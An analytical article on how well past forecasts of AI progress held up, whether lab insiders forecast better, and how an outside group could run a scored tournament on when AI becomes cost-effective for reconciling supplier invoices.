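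Prieto doubts that all the questions were relevant. Some tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and short-term counts of papers may depend on conference deadlines. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere adds that such questions have little to do with anyone's decisions. For example, the bookkeeper's employer would gain nothing from an accurate forecast of how many papers on language processing will appear by 2030.

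In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and answered some short-term questions about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

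| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models raised all four scores, so the superforecasters made something closer to one big mistake than four separate ones. Their probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but only if the results were independent.

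The same people who underestimated AI were far too optimistic about green energy, so they didn't have a general habit of underestimating technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. As individuals, they failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving figures, so they might do worse for a task that AI is just starting to handle. Still, anyone who pays a panel to forecast AI's progress on invoices should check whether its forecasts are more accurate than trend extrapolation.

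### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters who expect rapid progress might avoid these mistakes. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, recruited 421 people to predict how far AI would progress by the end of the year. Half of them expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
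|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
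| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, though the starting values make some look better than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two thirds of participants submitted their forecasts after the announcement.

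SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which forecasters overestimated AI scores. Some argued that coding suits models that reason before answering, and that labs work hard on this test because they advertise their scores. Others noted that the score had already reached 72% and expected it to climb quickly to the maximum, as scores on other benchmarks had done. Epoch AI found these arguments reasonable and had no good explanation for why the score stopped at 81%.

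Many forecasters predicted Cybench scores by reasoning that the benchmark was hard rather than by extending the existing trend. Many also expected labs to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The median revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because of old data. AI Digest gave participants a starting figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the combined figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of the December figure would have been about $22 billion. The old data therefore explains about 40% of the error. The rest is because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, when many participants had expected it to double or triple.

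Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are. They put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its ratings in April, so nobody could settle the question about persuasion. A task forecast that relies on one company's categories could also become impossible to settle if the company changes them.

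AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026 and covers the year to December, so it has no final results yet. Its questions on uplift, meaning how much AI helps people, may be closer to usefulness than any in the 2025 round.

Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, contained many predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

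### Too conservative within weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made new predictions on 14 January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about 5 hours. She expected the horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she considered this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

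METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after the previous leader. Cotra had based her forecast mostly on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, taken from the trend since 2019. In 2025 the horizon doubled every 3.5 months, and that pace would have given a forecast of 54 hours. She concluded that she should have used the trend from the last year instead of the last seven years. Todd gives a similar reason for his own early misses, saying his forecasts often fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the one since 2024.

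METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 doesn't prove Cotra's January forecast wrong, because its range ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Better evidence against it is that the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least once in six attempts. The forecast hasn't resolved, and perhaps nobody will be able to settle it, because METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours. According to a second-hand report, GPT-6 Astra manages tasks of about a working week. If that refers to 50% success, the model is near the top of Cotra's January range but far short of her revised guess.

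The better trend is also easy to pick in hindsight. Using only the latest year's growth would have worked well in 2025 and 2026, but it would badly overshoot in a year when progress slowed. An employer who is unsure which trend will hold can report the date each trend gives, as in the earlier invoice calculation, instead of a compromise between them.

### How few forecasts concern real use

Benchmark scores and revenue have mostly beaten the forecasts, while computing power, paper counts and public concern have fallen short. Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer, and it recommends collecting more. It also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict but more useful only at the rate sceptics predict.

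Revenue is the best evidence against Patel's view, since customers are unlikely to spend almost five times as much on something they find no more useful. But revenue is a poor measure of how useful AI is for any one task. It would rise if programmers spent twice as much, even if bookkeepers spent nothing. Firms also pay for products they are only trying out.

Few forecasts of actual AI use have known outcomes. Todd reports one from the LEAP panel, whose members mostly expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%. The panel's starting figure for late 2024 was also about 4%, so they had expected almost no growth. Firms' predictions to the Census Bureau about their own AI use were closer, but covered only six months. In METR's first trial, programmers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down.

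Before the experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the paper's coauthors estimated the chance that an AI agent, given an unpublished research question, would write a paper that the question's original authors would accept. Seven gave 30% or less, four gave between 40% and 60%, and one gave 95%. The experiment produced two papers, and the original authors rejected both. If each paper had a 25% chance of being accepted, both would be rejected 56% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, both would be rejected 25% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence against the 95% forecast, but it doesn't show which of the other forecasts were more accurate.

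These cases are too few and too different to show that forecasts usually err in one direction. LEAP's members expected too little use, METR's programmers expected too much benefit, and most of the coauthors may have been about right. So the fact that forecasters keep underestimating benchmarks doesn't justify moving a forecast for invoices two years earlier. Ho's dated forecasts for his own three tasks would add a little evidence, but none has resolved.

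### Does short-range skill carry over?

Forecasters earn their reputations mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so, because the answers to those questions are known. Sempere, a member of a forecasting group, warns that they may have learned habits that fail over longer periods. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is usually good advice for the next six months but may be bad for the next ten years. Forecasters also get few chances to learn from long-range mistakes.

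Over a few years, a forecaster who gives the wrong odds can score better than one who gives the right odds. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a new product makes AI worth using for most firms' invoices. One forecaster says 10% every year, and another says it won't happen. There is a 59% chance that the product still hasn't appeared after five years, and in that case the second forecaster has the better score.

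Evidence on the accuracy of earlier forecasts about AI tasks is limited. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the most accurate forecasters on short-term questions did not share a consistent view about long-term risks, so their accuracy couldn't be used to decide which long-term view to believe. Prieto found no loss of accuracy on questions that closed about two years before the answer, compared with those that closed less than a year before.

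Sempere also cites psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. In a later study, 25-year forecasts of slow-changing political facts were fairly accurate. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.07, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. But things that rarely change are much easier to predict, and the use of AI at work is changing quickly.

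## Do forecasters need access to a frontier lab?

Few of the forecasters in these surveys and tournaments have probably worked at a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable models. If lab staff know what is coming, outsiders may underestimate AI only because they lack that knowledge. The bookkeeper's employer might then learn more from a friend at Anthropic than from any test of AI on her own invoices.

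Inside access does help with some questions. For a task like reconciling invoices, though, most of the missing information is at firms like hers.

### What lab staff know

The argument for needing access is that lab employees have information that outsiders get late or never. They can use a model months before anyone can buy it, and some of them know how much computing power the next training run will get and which tasks it will cover. They can also look at logs of what customers ask for, and perhaps see whether firms that try AI for invoices are still using it three months later.

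Some recent surprises fit this argument. Anyone who saw METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview early would have known that the starting figure in LEAP's spring 2026 survey was one doubling out of date. OpenAI's announcement of o3 similarly made the starting figures in AI Digest's survey for 2025 out of date.

Revenue is another example, because labs know their own sales. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that up-to-date figures would have removed only part of the error in AI Digest's revenue forecast.

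All of these questions are about a lab's own models or accounts. To forecast how useful AI will be for invoices, someone has to know what a firm's records look like, what standard the bookkeeper applies, what a missed error costs and why the owner has kept the same software for six years. Lab staff don't normally know any of this. Once a model is on sale, an employer can test it on her own records, paying only for usage.

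### How much is early access worth?

Suppose a lab employee sees every model 4 months before its release. If time horizons double every 4 months, she is one doubling ahead of everyone else. The table compares that lead with other things a forecaster might find out.

| What the forecaster finds out | Doublings | Months, if horizons double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| How good a model is, 4 months before release | 1 | 4 |
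| How good a model is, a year before release | 3 | 12 |
| That new training will make horizons for invoices 10 times longer | 3.3 | 13 |
| Whether the 50-fold gap between software and computer use applies to invoices | 5.6 | 23 |

Early access also does little to narrow a long-range forecast. With the 50-fold gap, the employer's wait was 24 months if horizons double every 4 months and 42 if they double every 7. The lab employee already knows about the next doubling, so she has only five left to estimate. Those five will take 20 to 35 months from the model's release, which is 4 months away. Her forecast is therefore 24 to 39 months, a range of 15 months instead of 18. If an outsider discovers that an agent can read the firm's records directly, the gap doesn't apply, and the estimated wait falls from 24 months to 1.5.

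Training plans are much more valuable. When Ho forecast AI's progress on his own tasks, he had to use the size of different job markets to guess which skills labs would work on. Some lab employees wouldn't need to guess. If they knew their lab was about to train a model on thousands of sets of accounts, they could reasonably move the date they forecast for invoices a year or more earlier.

But an employee usually knows the plans of only one lab. Suppose four labs each have a 20% chance of training a model for invoices next year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. An employee who learns her own lab won't do it should lower her estimate only to 49%, because the other three still might. If she learns her lab will, she can raise it to 100%. Inside knowledge is therefore much more useful when the answer is yes than when it is no.

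### Do people in the industry forecast differently?

The LEAP panel offers some evidence, because its 339 experts include people from the AI industry as well as computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they identified the industry staff by their work on leading models or their jobs at well-funded AI companies. The panel pays participants more for accurate forecasts, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each monthly survey.

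Differences between the four groups were small and rarely statistically significant. Individual experts disagreed much more. A quarter of them put the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. But these disagreements had little to do with whether an expert worked in industry.

If industry staff had private information that mattered for these questions, we would expect their forecasts to stand out, but this test has limits. Only 57 of the 1,640 industry candidates took part (3.5%, compared with 8% to 11% in the other groups), and people with the most valuable secrets may have been the least willing to join. "Industry" also includes many companies that don't train frontier models. With 57 people, any percentage has a margin of error of up to 13 points, so we could easily miss a moderate difference.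 Many of the early questions were also about 2030 or 2040, for which having information a few months early would hardly matter.

Murphy and colleagues report that the heads of the labs predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel expects it later. Working at a lab doesn't seem to be enough to make someone predict such an early date, since the forecasts of industry staff on the panel didn't differ much from those of the economists.

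### LEAP's record so far

LEAP's early results suggest that its panel underestimates how well AI will do on tests. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

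An OpenAI employee who had tried GPT-5.2 on similar problems might have avoided that mistake. The mistake is also smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set contained 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three while GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two.

The spring 2026 forecasts have a problem that access to a lab would not fix. The median forecast of 3.4 hours for the 80% horizon at the end of the year implied a doubling about every 7 months. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert did not expect the horizon to reach 8 hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so progress would have to slow to one doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, and the public in 2037. The experts may have had good reasons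 to expect a slowdown, but they could have done this arithmetic with public data.

The panel's forecast of AI use at work seems to have suffered from poor public data, so a better survey of workers would have helped them more than access to OpenAI. Murphy and colleagues had shown them a starting figure of 2% from an earlier version of the source. Panellists who relied on it were predicting that use would double by the end of 2025, even though their forecast of 4% looks like one of almost no growth.

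Panellists have since moved some way towards the labs' view. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. A 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. This suggests that the panel now considers its first forecasts too cautious, though it doesn't prove the labs right.

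LEAP's questions have become more varied, though none of the recent ones is about a single office task. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a question about how much US chatbot users would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median expert put the average at about $450 in 2026, and at $1,500 in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. This measures usefulness, but across everything people do with AI, and panellists noted that a few heavy users raise the average a lot.

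None of this evidence directly compares the accuracy of lab staff and outsiders, which would require scoring both groups' forecasts of when AI will become useful for the same tasks. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the accuracy of their expert groups, but their 2025 paper compares only the forecasts. Specialists and superforecasters were similarly accurate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which is some evidence that forecasters don't need special knowledge, but a specialist in AI doesn't necessarily have access to a lab.

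### Anthropic's prediction

The best-known forecast from inside a lab is Anthropic's. In March 2025, the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work by themselves for days or weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described millions of copies of such a system working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

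In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to make this prediction checkable. He took powerful AI to mean AI that could do nearly all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote research work of most companies in the relevant sciences, and the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. He will count the prediction as false if AI is obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027.

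Anthropic also did not give a clear probability. It wrote "we expect" in its blog post but said in its formal submission that such systems "could emerge", and Amodei had added in his original essay that they might take much longer. Greenblatt settled on 50% as a fair reading of these statements. His own estimate was about 6%, mainly because the prediction required much faster progress than past trends suggested.

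He then worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should happen before then. Anthropic hadn't published checkpoints like these, so the path is his reconstruction.

| Date | What AI does inside a lab on this path |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Speeds up research engineers 1.8-fold and usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Speeds them up almost threefold and usually succeeds at two-week tasks |
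| September 2026 | Speeds them up about fivefold and usually succeeds at tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Does virtually all AI research and development |

In November 2026 the prediction was still open, because the test date was more than seven months away. Progress seems to be behind this path but ahead of what Greenblatt expected. He had calculated that METR's trend would put the 80% horizon at 3 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours in May.

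The September row can also be roughly checked. Greenblatt guessed that horizons for engineering tasks inside a lab are about half as long as METR's. If GPT-6 Astra can do tasks on METR's tests that take a person about a working week, its horizon inside a lab would be about two and a half days. That is longer than the roughly one day he had expected by December, but far short of the many months that the path to powerful AI required by September. Astra's figure is uncertain, but even doubling or tripling it wouldn't close the gap.

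The models also failed to design useful AI tests for METR, which would be surprising if AI research were nearly automated. But METR found faster progress inside Anthropic, and the company's prediction depends on that kind of acceleration. The prediction will probably be wrong, though it looks less far-fetched than it did in 2025.

One miss wouldn't show that lab staff are bad forecasters. The chance that powerful AI doesn't arrive on time is 94% on Greenblatt's view and 50% on Anthropic's, so a miss would favour his view by only about two to one. An on-time arrival would favour Anthropic's view by about eight to one, and outsiders should then trust lab forecasts much more.

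Amodei had made an earlier prediction, in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Later that year, Greenblatt believed this hadn't happened, although what counts as code "written by AI" is disputable. He also considered the share of code written by AI a poor measure of usefulness. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, even though it was probably writing most of the code they kept.

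People with the same access also reach different conclusions. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. The prediction seems to depend at least as much on interpretation of the evidence as on access to it.

Which forecast the bookkeeper's employer believes still affects whom she should hire. Suppose she thinks powerful AI could certainly do most of the bookkeeper's job, and that if it hasn't arrived by July 2027, there is still a 10% chance that AI could take over most of the job by then. With Greenblatt's 6% chance of powerful AI, her overall estimate is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.10, or about 15%. With Anthropic's 50%, it is 55%. In the earlier example, she should hire a contractor instead of a permanent replacement if her estimate is above 40%. Greenblatt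 said he might raise his estimate to 15% if AI met the June checkpoint, but that would raise hers only to 24%.

### What labs publish and what they gain from it

Labs publish some of their private data, as Anthropic does in its Economic Index reports. These show forecasters which tasks people already use AI for and roughly how often it seems to succeed.

A lab's chat logs are less informative about usefulness than their size suggests, even for someone who has all of them. A chat about a disputed invoice, for example, usually ends before the bookkeeper finds out whether the answer was right. Chat counts are also a poor measure of adoption.

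When a bookkeeper uses AI through her accounting program, the program's maker may know more than the lab about how useful AI is for invoices. The lab receives the maker's requests mixed with requests from thousands of other firms. The maker can see how often bookkeepers correct a suggested match and how many turn the feature off after a month. A forecaster looking for inside information about bookkeeping should probably ask the software company first.

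Labs could still help forecasters a lot, with little effort, by publishing the share of businesses that start using AI for a task and are still using it six months later. People may try a product out of curiosity, but they seldom keep paying for months unless they think it is worth the money.

Labs' forecasts call for more caution than their data, because labs sell AI and raise money from investors who hope it will replace a great deal of paid work. A prediction that AI will soon do most office work helps them do both. Anthropic also made its prediction while advising the government on AI policy, and an early date makes that advice seem more urgent. Amodei may still believe what he says, but a lab loses little if its forecast turns out too early, whereas LEAP's experts earn less when theirs are wrong.

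A lab's date may also be a target. OpenAI has said it aims to automate AI research by March 2028, but Jakub Pachocki, who announced the date, said the company might be quite wrong. Greenblatt couldn't tell how much of this was a prediction and how much was an ambitious goal. A goal is useful evidence of where a lab will spend its money, but the employer shouldn't assume the lab has a 50% chance of meeting it.

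### What outsiders can't do

Outsiders can't test a model that a lab keeps to itself. Greenblatt expects lab employees to be able to tell fairly easily whether AI has automated their research, while the public may have to wait for evidence. Governments can also restrict access, which kept the Remote Labor Index team from finishing its tests of Claude Fable 5. LEAP has asked its panel when a major government will restrict a model's release, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

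Forecasters without lab access could miss a first success, since a model could reconcile a month of invoices inside a lab without anyone else hearing of it. Lack of access matters much less for the usefulness threshold, because an employer can save money only with a model she can buy. The question can specify a system that any US firm can buy, and the forecaster can then allow for a delay in its release. A one-in-four chance that the right model comes out a year late adds three months to the expected wait.

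Safety filters lower some scores, as they did on GDPx. They are unlikely to affect work on invoices, and where they do affect a task, they are part of the product that customers get. Testers should record refusals separately from mistakes, because a lab can relax a filter much faster than it can teach a model a new skill. In biology or computer security, a lab might give approved customers a less restricted version, and outsiders without approval can't say how useful it is.

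Labs can probably also get more out of their own models than the employer can. An outsider can narrow the difference by hiring someone good with AI tools, but a failed test shows only that one set-up failed. But Greenblatt notes that labs may tune a model on their own code and concentrate its training on AI research, so it could be at its best on the work lab staff see every day. Someone who watches AI transform programming at Anthropic may therefore expect too much of it in a small firm's accounts department.

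Cost is a smaller obstacle for a task like this one. Running a model on one month of invoices costs 8 dollars, so running four models on the last 12 months costs 384 dollars. The bookkeeper then needs 45 minutes to check each result, which adds 1,440 dollars. A lab would also have to pay for that checking, and would first have to find a bookkeeper. The same test of the system that costs 500 dollars a month would cost 6,000 dollars. The employer could instead try it on two months and stop if it fails both, or share the cost with other firms that have similar accounts.

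Outsiders can't buy anything that shows what a lab plans to train for next. The employer can look for hints, such as a lab recruiting accountants to write practice tasks or announcing a partnership with the maker of her accounting program. Even if she sees neither, she should allow for a lab suddenly prioritizing invoices, which could make the date a year earlier than her tests suggest.

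## How can an outside group run a tournament on task usefulness?

An outside group can run a tournament without knowing any lab's plans. Every three months, it can ask people to predict how well the best models on sale will handle a firm's invoices, then test the models. Lab employees could enter too, and comparing their scores with other entrants' would show whether inside knowledge helps with such questions.

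### Running the tests

Forecasters need a series of test results to predict. An outside group could produce them in five steps:

1. Collect tasks from people who do them for a living, along with the files they used. None of it should have appeared in public.
2. Fix the standard of work, the software the AI can use, the most a run may cost and the help a person may give.
3. Have practitioners grade AI and human work without knowing which is which.
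4. Repeat the test every quarter with the best models on sale.
5. Settle the forecasting questions by a rule written before anyone makes a forecast.

A project in research mathematics already does something close to the first four steps. First Proof (2026), which tests AI on mathematical problems, held its third round in October. Each of five AI systems had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human input. Three days after the last run, 30 experts met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymized solutions. The round took less than two weeks from the first run to the published results, and the next is due in January 2027.

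First Proof's results also show why organisers should limit spending. GPT-6 Astra answered 7 of the 10 problems correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, answered 9 for $1,888, or about $189 per problem. That price may be a bargain for a mathematician, but it is more than the $160 a bookkeeper charges to do a month of invoices.

Most work has no single correct answer, which makes it harder to grade. The automated grader for *GDPval* (2025) is only experimental, and the main scores still come from expert comparisons. Comparisons show which piece of work is better, but the threshold for usefulness depends on cost. Graders should therefore also record whether they would accept the work, as Epoch does when it tests AI on its own staff's tasks, and how many minutes they would need to fix it.

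Invoices are harder to collect than mathematical problems because they are confidential. Organisers would have to remove bank details and get each firm's permission to send its records to AI companies, under terms that forbid training on them. Some firms will refuse, and those that agree may have tidier accounts than the rest.

### A full question about invoices

Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, argues that a forecast is only as good as the question behind it. He points to prediction markets that resolved on a technicality unrelated to what people thought they were betting on. Hatch's firm, Good Judgment, sells forecasts by superforecasters, so he has an interest in stressing how much skill the work takes, but he is right about questions. This one is long because each rule closes off a possible argument:

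*In which quarterly round of 2027, if any, will an AI system first reconcile a month of supplier invoices for less than it costs to have a bookkeeper do it?*

- Answers: Forecasters give the probability that this will have happened by the end of March, June, September and December.
- Records: Eight US firms each supply three months of records that the tournament hasn't used before, with 150 to 250 invoices a month.
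- Systems: Organisers test the two highest-ranked models from different companies on a public index named in advance, and the most widely used accounting program with AI matching. Any US firm must be able to buy them on the first day of the round.
- Set-up: Each system gets the firm's accounts, shared folders and emails with suppliers. A specialist may spend eight hours connecting it, but nobody may help during a run. A run may cost at most 50 dollars.
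- First test: Each system attempts three months. It qualifies for the full test if an experienced bookkeeper would accept at least two of the results after no more than an hour of corrections.
- Full test: The system does all 24 months. One bookkeeper checks each result and corrects or rejects it, while another does the same month without AI.
- Cost: The cost with AI is the price of the run, a share of the set-up spread over two years, and the reviewer's time at 40 dollars an hour. For a rejected month, organisers add what the human version cost. An accountant then examines both finished versions without knowing which is which, and each remaining error adds 200 dollars.
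- Result: The answer is the first round in which the average month costs less with AI than without it.

The organisers should settle likely disputes in advance too.

| Case | What happens |
|---|---|
| A system leaves five invoices for a person to decide | The reviewer does them, and her time counts |
| A system crashes or refuses a month | It gets one restart, and then the month counts as rejected |
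| A software company's own staff secretly match some invoices | Organisers drop the product and test the next most popular one |
| A company withdraws its model during the round | The next model on the index replaces it and starts again |
| Wages or software prices change | The hourly rate stays at 40 dollars, and organisers use software prices from the first day of the round |
| A system passes in June, but none passes in September | The answer is still June |
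| Suppliers switch to invoices that match themselves | Organisers replace the firm, or cancel the question without scoring it if they can't find eight firms |

A full test costs about $7,000, mostly to pay the bookkeepers who do the work without AI. Testing 30 tasks in each of four rounds would cost $840,000, so it makes sense to screen systems with a cheap first test. A system whose work is usable 65% of the time qualifies for the full test in 72% of first tests, while one whose work is usable 20% of the time qualifies in only 10%.

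The figure of 200 dollars per error suits a firm whose suppliers refund double payments. Organisers could publish a second version of the question with 2,000 dollars per error for firms that lose more from each one. Its answer would depend more on luck, because a single missed error in 24 months would add 83 dollars to the average monthly cost, compared with 8 dollars in the first version.

Repeated tests also give a system more chances to pass by luck. A system that isn't quite good enough but has a 10% chance of passing each quarter has a 34% chance of passing at least once in a year. Making it also pass a second full test on new records each time would reduce that to about 4%. Without the second test, forecasters have to allow for luck, since they are predicting a test result and not AI's true cost.

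### Scoring a forecast of a date

To score the four probabilities, organisers can compare each with what had happened by that deadline, counting 1 if a system had passed and 0 if none had. Suppose a forecaster gives 10%, 25%, 45% and 60%, and a system first passes in the third quarter. Her score is the average squared error:

((0.10 − 0)² + (0.25 − 0)² + (0.45 − 1)² + (0.60 − 1)²) / 4 = 0.134

Lower scores are better. The table compares her with three other forecasters.

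| Forecast | March | June | September | December | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 10% | 25% | 45% | 60% | 0.134 |
| Certain it will happen in the second quarter | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.250 |
| No idea | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Certain it won't happen in 2027 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |

A contest that gave points only for naming the right quarter would score the second and last forecasts as equally wrong, even though the second missed by three months and the last predicted that AI wouldn't pass at all.

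This scoring rule is proper, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a pass by September is q and reports p. She expects a squared error of (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Her report affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. If she believes 45%, she expects a score of 0.2475 if she reports that and 0.27 if she reports 60% to look bold. The same argument applies at every deadline, so it also applies to the average.

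If the score were the distance between her probability and the outcome, without squaring, she would do better to lie. An honest 45% would give an expected score of 0.495, while reporting 0% would give 0.45. A contest with that rule would fill up with forecasts of 0% and 100%.

Even with a good scoring rule, badly designed prizes can encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that forecasting contests can reward strategic gambling. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will pass all 30 tasks this year or none of them. Someone who honestly says 50% for every task is sure to score 0.25. Someone who says 100% for every task has an even chance of scoring a perfect 0 or the worst possible score of 1. If only the winner is paid, and other entrants have gambled on both outcomes, the honest forecaster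 will win nothing.

Organisers can reduce the temptation by dividing the money among many forecasters according to their scores. They should also score each person's current forecast every day of the contest, which rewards people for updating when a new model comes out. Finally, they should enter a simple trend extrapolation for comparison.

### What it would cost

For example, a tournament might cover 30 tasks and test 3 models on each, with 3 attempts per model. That gives 270 pieces of AI work a round. Grading each piece takes an hour and costs 40 dollars, and running the model costs between 10 and 31 dollars.

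| Item | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grading AI work | $10,800 | $43,200 |
| Running the models | $2,700 to $8,370 | $10,800 to $33,480 |
| Total | $13,500 to $19,170 | $54,000 to $76,680 |

Blind grading also needs some human work to mix in with the AI's. If a person spends 4 hours on one version of each task and a grader spends an hour on it, that adds 24,000 dollars over four rounds. Full tests for five of the tasks would add 35,000 dollars more. Organisers would still need to pay for prizes, staff and collecting the tasks, and a year's salary for one good organiser could easily exceed the cost of grading.

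A foundation or a trade association could afford a tournament on 30 tasks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes hiring experts to write and grade tasks as prohibitively expensive for anyone without OpenAI's money, which is probably true for a set as large as GDPval. The full GDPval set has 1,320 tasks, and grading nine pieces of work per task at 40 dollars a piece would cost about 475,000 dollars a round.

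Prize money varies a lot between existing contests. Metaculus (2026) offers $175,000 a year in its tournaments for AI forecasters and far less in its contest on the future of work.

### Why employment questions aren't enough

Metaculus's Labor Automation Tournament, which began in 2026, is the closest example already running. It has 93 questions and $35,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for good comments. The table gives median forecasts from 18 October, as reported in Metaculus's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026). The employment figures are changes since 2025.

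| Forecast | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Total US employment | −0.7% | −3.3% |
| Software developers | −6.6% | −11.0% |
| Financial specialists | −3.7% | −12.9% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −4.4% | −10.3% |
| Registered nurses | +8.3% | +13.3% |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 10.3% | 11.8% |
| Workers who use AI daily | 53% | 66% |

The forecast for daily use implies very fast adoption, since Metaculus puts the share at 15% in May 2026. But like LEAP's question about work hours, the forecast combines all kinds of work.

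The employment forecasts are even less informative about a single task. Reconciling invoices takes the bookkeeper about 2.5% of her month. If AI took over this work at every firm, and firms cut jobs in exact proportion, about 40,000 of the country's 1.6 million bookkeeping jobs would disappear. In practice, a firm with one bookkeeper would keep her and give her something else to do. A recession, or a change in tax rules that gives bookkeepers more work, could easily have a larger effect on employment.

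Employment also reacts slowly. Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster in the tournament, notes in a Metaculus post that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though their task was already practically obsolete. Anyone who used employment to date when digital cameras became useful would have picked a date years too late.

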